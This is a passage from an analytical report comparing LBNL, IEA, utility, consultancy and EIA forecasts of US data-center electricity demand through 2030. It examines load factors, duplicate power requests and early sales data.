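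A difference in how much servers are assumed to work makes the gap in equipment even larger than the gap in electricity. The IEA says it uses the operating assumptions from LBNL's 2024 report, which had inference servers working 40% of the time, but LBNL has since halved that figure. With LBNL's newer assumption, the IEA's servers would use less electricity and its US forecast would probably be lower still.

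### The forecast that failed in 2016

Shipment-based forecasts can be wrong, as LBNL's 2016 report shows. It estimated that data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014 and projected, in its Current Trends scenario, that use would stay flat through 2020. LBNL now estimates that use was about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and reached 76 TWh by 2018. From 2018 to 2020, use was above every scenario in the 2016 report.

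The main reason was that the forecast did not include GPU servers for AI, which companies began installing in large numbers. These servers' electricity use grew from under 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. Shipments of all servers, which had been steady at around 3 million a year for a decade, more than doubled by 2022.

The 2016 report also made errors that raised its estimates. It assumed that the power of the largest servers would keep growing by 7% a year and reach 20 kW by 2020, about twice what LBNL's 2024 report considers realistic. This helped make the starting estimate too high, but the forecast for 2018 onward was still too low.

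LBNL still uses the same equations, which did not cause the earlier error. They work well for equipment that companies have already bought or ordered, but chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and most of the servers that will be running in 2030 have not been ordered yet. LBNL's current scenarios again exclude technological breakthroughs and sharp changes in the market, so they could miss another shift like the one after 2016. This time the forecast could be too high or too low, because the scenarios exclude a sudden fall in demand for AI chips as well as another boom.

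The 2024 forecast has had only one early test. LBNL's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range it had projected for that year, partly because IDC lowered its count of GPUs already shipped. But the estimate and the projection come from the same model. Very few companies publish their data centers' electricity use, so LBNL has had to revise its estimates of past years as well as its forecasts.

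## Utility and consultancy forecasts, and what recorded demand shows

Utilities base their forecasts largely on customer requests, and their combined forecast implies more electricity use in 2030 than any scenario from EPRI, LBNL or the IEA. Consultancies' forecasts range more widely, and several are given only in gigawatts. Electricity sales in 2025 and 2026 provide an early check on all these forecasts.

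### What utilities expect

Each year, utilities and grid operators file forecasts of peak load and energy use with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The consultancy Grid Strategies has added up these filings since 2023. In the November 2025 edition of its report, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson and colleagues found that utilities expect the national summer peak to rise from 829 GW in 2025 to 995 GW in 2030. This increase of 166 GW compares with 24 GW forecast for the same five years in the 2022 filings.

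Adding up the filings takes some judgment, because some planning areas lie inside others and could be counted twice, and some utilities report in the wrong units. Grid Strategies also replaces filed forecasts with newer ones when they are available, which added 16 GW for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator in the central states. The 2024 filings showed growth of only about 65 GW, but updates that utilities published separately had already raised the figure to 127 GW. The one-year jump was therefore smaller than the filings alone suggest.

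Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Factories add about 30 GW, and oil, gas and mining add 10 GW. Everything else, including electric vehicles and heating, adds about 30 GW. Few utilities publish a full breakdown, so these are estimates.

The 90 GW is growth in peak load, so comparing it with the other forecasts of total energy use in 2030 requires a load factor and a starting point. The utility Dominion reported a load factor of 82% for its large data centers in 2024. At that load factor, 90 GW of new peak load would use about 646 TWh a year. Adding the 234 TWh that LBNL's figures imply for 2025 gives roughly 880 TWh in 2030, above the top of both EPRI's range (790 TWh) and LBNL's (843 TWh).

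Wilson and colleagues think the data-center part is about 25 GW too high. They compared it with two other estimates:

- The investment bank TD Cowen used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030.
- Cleanview, a company that tracks data-center projects, listed about 60 GW due to start operating before 2030.

On the same assumptions, growth of 65 GW would bring total use to about 700 TWh, well inside LBNL's range. LBNL's reference case implies slightly less growth in peak demand, about 58 GW from 2025 to 2030.

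The evidence for the 25 GW correction is limited, however. TD Cowen's projection dates from mid-2024, and Cleanview may not track every project. A newer, chip-based estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF is much higher, with US data-center demand reaching about 118 GW in 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). If that figure is peak load, it implies growth of about 85 GW from 2025, close to the utilities' 90 GW, but if it is building capacity, load would grow far less.

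Utilities' forecasts can also be too low. Growth in peak load from 2022 to 2025 was 18 GW in the 2022 filings and 25 GW in the 2025 filings. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, leaves new data centers out of its forecast because it expects them to arrange their own power. PJM was considering changes that could raise its 2030 figure by as much as 27 GW. ERCOT, by contrast, had already taken 62 GW off the forecasts it received from local grid companies and still expects 53 GW of growth, about a third of the national total.

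The November 2025 edition was still the newest in late August 2026, according to Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, so its figures predate EPRI's and LBNL's current forecasts.

### Duplicate requests and load factors

A developer looking for a site may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the national total counts the same data center several times. John Wilson of Grid Strategies told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that utilities have not usually asked customers whether they are pursuing other sites. More utilities now ask, but a company may not answer honestly, and the staff who fill in the application may not know about the other sites.

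Duplicate requests can mislead utilities about where demand will appear as well as how much there will be. If one developer files the same 1 GW project in three states, two of the utilities could build power plants for a customer that never comes. Wilson said that if shortages of chips and other components delay construction, the 90 GW might prove correct for 2032 instead of 2030.

Some utilities are making speculative requests more expensive. AEP Ohio requires large new data centers to pay for up to 85% of their contracted capacity, even if they use less. Dominion has proposed requiring collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, with exemptions. Such rules should reduce duplicate requests in future forecasts, but many were new or still pending when Wilson and colleagues reviewed them.

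The filings also imply a suspiciously high load factor for the new demand. Utilities expect energy use to grow by 5.7% a year but peak load by only 3.7%, which works out to a load factor of 96%, compared with about 60% for the whole US system. Wilson told Utility Dive that he first thought the 96% was a mistake.

The result is above 100% for two of the largest regions. ERCOT expects 498 TWh of new energy use, an average of 57 GW, but only 53 GW of new peak load, which gives 107%. The same calculation gives about 103% for PJM. A region can exceed 100% if existing customers use more power outside peak hours, although a single customer cannot, because its average use cannot be higher than its peak. In New York, where electric heating raises winter use without raising the summer peak, the figure is 150%.

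Wilson and colleagues suspect that this is only part of the explanation and that some utilities assume new data centers will run at or near full load all year. Maintenance alone makes that unlikely. Grid Strategies' own adjustment for SPP implies the same unlikely level of use, adding 138 TWh for 15.7 GW of peak load, a load factor of about 100%. Without that adjustment, expected national use in 2030 falls from 5,729 to 5,591 TWh, and annual growth from 5.7% to 5.2%.

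At a 100% load factor, 90 GW of data-center growth would use 788 TWh a year, 142 TWh more than at Dominion's 82%. If utilities did assume 100%, correcting the load factor to 82% and removing the extra 25 GW would together cut the 2030 national forecast by 321 TWh. Growth would still be about 4.5% a year.

Utilities have little past data on such customers that could improve these assumptions. In *Forecasting for Large Loads*, Wilson and Meyer (2025) identify this lack of data, along with fast-changing technology, as a central difficulty for forecasters.

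### The consultancies' figures

McKinsey forecast in 2024 that US data centers would use 606 TWh in 2030, or 11.7% of national demand. LBNL notes that its reference case of 649 TWh, which is 7% higher, is close to this. But McKinsey put 2023 use at 147 TWh and LBNL put it at 176 TWh, so McKinsey expected faster growth. McKinsey has published little about the model behind its figure, so it is hard to tell whether the two forecasts are close for the same reasons.

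Also in 2024, Goldman Sachs expected data centers to use 8% of US electricity in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. If the national total were 4,500 TWh, that would be about 360 TWh, less than EPRI's current low scenario. Goldman Sachs assumed growth of about 15% a year, the same rate as the highest of EPRI's May 2024 scenarios. In February 2025 the bank raised its worldwide forecast slightly, from a 160% increase by 2030 to 165%. Its 8% forecast for the US is best read as predating the recent surge in construction.

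451 Research, part of S&P Global, forecast in October 2025 that data centers would need 134.4 GW from the grid in 2030, up from about 50 GW in 2024. These figures can't be average loads, because LBNL's estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is an average of 22 GW, or 43% of 451 Research's figure for that year. If that ratio held, 134.4 GW would correspond to about 510 TWh in 2030. At LBNL's 50% utilization, it would correspond to about 590 TWh. Both conversions are rough because 451 Research includes cryptocurrency mining and leaves out data centers that companies run for their own use.

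| Forecast | Published | Figure for 2030 | Approximate annual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | 8% of US electricity | 360 TWh |
| 451 Research | October 2025 | 134.4 GW | 510–590 TWh |
| McKinsey | 2024 | 606 TWh | 606 TWh |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 118 GW | 520–850 TWh |
| Utilities, less 25 GW | November 2025 | 65 GW of peak growth | 700 TWh |
| Utilities, as filed | November 2025 | 90 GW of peak growth | 880 TWh |

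The range for BloombergNEF is wide because it covers two readings of the gigawatt figures. The low end assumes they are requested capacity at 50% utilization, and the high end assumes they are peak load with an 82% load factor.

### The developers' business model

London Economics, a consultancy, argues that developers' business model makes forecasts too high. Many developers secure land and a power supply first, then look for a tenant to use the data center. A site with power is also worth more than one without. Several developers may therefore request power in the hope of winning the same tenant, and most of their projects will fail even if every request is serious.

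This is a good reason to distrust raw totals of requests, and it fits what Wilson told Utility Dive about customers who pursue several sites. It applies less to forecasters who discount the requests, as ERCOT and EPRI do. Their discounts may still be too small, but the business model alone isn't enough to tell whether they are.

Speculative requests for power do not explain LBNL's forecast, because LBNL counts servers and chips rather than planned projects. Its reference case is still in the upper middle of the published range, above McKinsey's 606 TWh and the roughly 575 TWh implied by EPRI's Medium scenario.

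But LBNL's result doesn't prove the utilities right. Their 880 TWh is above even LBNL's highest scenario. LBNL's method may also overestimate demand, because it relies on forecasts of chip sales, which depend on what technology companies plan to spend. If those companies are too optimistic about AI, both the chip forecasts and the requests for power will be too high. And even a correct national total would not help a utility that had planned for a data center that was built in another state.

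### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes recorded electricity use and a monthly forecast for the current and following year. In October 2026, it forecast that use would grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Both rates are far below the 5.7% a year in the utilities' filings. The EIA expects use to grow by about 92 TWh in 2026, while 5.7% of the utilities' total for 2025 would be 247 TWh.

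The utilities' figure is a five-year average, so demand could still reach it if growth sped up sharply. After two years at the EIA's rates, a 32% rise by 2030 would require growth of about 8.4% a year from 2027, close to the 8.5% that Wilson and colleagues give for the 1950s.

The EIA's own forecast for 2027 has fallen a long way since the spring.

| EIA forecast | Growth in total use, 2026 | Growth in total use, 2027 |
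|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| August 2026 | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| October 2026 | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The May rates are from Facilities Dive, and the August rates follow from totals in Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026). Part of the later fall probably came from the Texas governor's August 3 announcement of a pause on new data-center development. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in September, cut expected 2027 sales in Texas and its neighboring states from 829 to 790 TWh. Without that cut, national sales would grow by about 2.7% in 2027 instead of 1.8%. The lower forecast is therefore weak evidence that developers want less power, but it makes the utilities' forecasts harder to meet, since Texas accounts for so much of the growth they expect.

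Commercial electricity sales are a closer test of the data-center forecasts because the commercial sector "includes computing demand", according to an EIA outlook quoted by the American Public Power Association. These sales reached a record 1,493 TWh in 2025, according to BOE Report (2026). Enerdata's growth rates imply that sales rose by about 42 TWh that year and will rise by about 55 TWh in 2026.

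| Growth in annual use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All commercial sales, EIA | 42 TWh | 55 TWh (forecast) |
| Data centers, LBNL reference case | 42 TWh | 68 TWh |
| Data centers, IEA Base Case | 41 TWh | 31 TWh |

The IEA's figure for 2026 is calculated as if its forecast growth were even from year to year. For 2025, LBNL and the IEA agree, and both are consistent with the sales data if the rest of the commercial sector did not grow. For 2026, the IEA's path leaves 24 TWh of growth for shops, offices and other commercial users, but on LBNL's path, data-center growth exceeds that of the entire commercial sector by 13 TWh, so other commercial use would have to shrink by about 1%.

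Commercial electricity use outside data centers seems unlikely to shrink in 2026. The EIA attributes part of the year's growth in power generation to cooling during a hot summer (EconoTimes, 2026), and hot weather also raises use in offices and shops. The EIA's forecast for commercial sales has also varied. In September it expected growth of 3.3%, or 49 TWh, Walton (2026) reported in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*.

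However, commercial sales may leave out some data-center electricity. Power that a data center generates on site is not a utility sale, but LBNL's method counts it because the servers use it. On-site plants averaging 1.5 GW would cover the 13 TWh. Wilson and colleagues cite the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's finding that only 9% of planned data centers include on-site generation, but that these projects make up a third of planned capacity. Most of that capacity was not yet running in 2025. One on-site plant they cite, in Abilene, Texas, is about 350 MW and could supply at most 3 TWh a year.

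Classification could also explain some of the gap, because a utility may record a very large data center as an industrial customer. Industrial sales should rise by about 13 TWh in 2026 at the 1.2% rate in Enerdata. Commercial and industrial growth together would then be about 68 TWh, the same as LBNL's figure for data centers alone. Without on-site power, LBNL's path fits the sales data only if data centers account for all the growth in both sectors, leaving none for new factories, which the EIA names as another source of growth. LBNL's figure for 2026 therefore looks somewhat high, unless on-site generation has grown quickly.

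A shortfall in one year would not rule out LBNL's forecast for 2030. If data centers accounted for 80% of the growth in commercial electricity demand in 2026, their use would rise by 44 TWh to about 278 TWh. It would then have to grow by 23.6% a year to reach 649 TWh in 2030, compared with 21% a year on LBNL's path.
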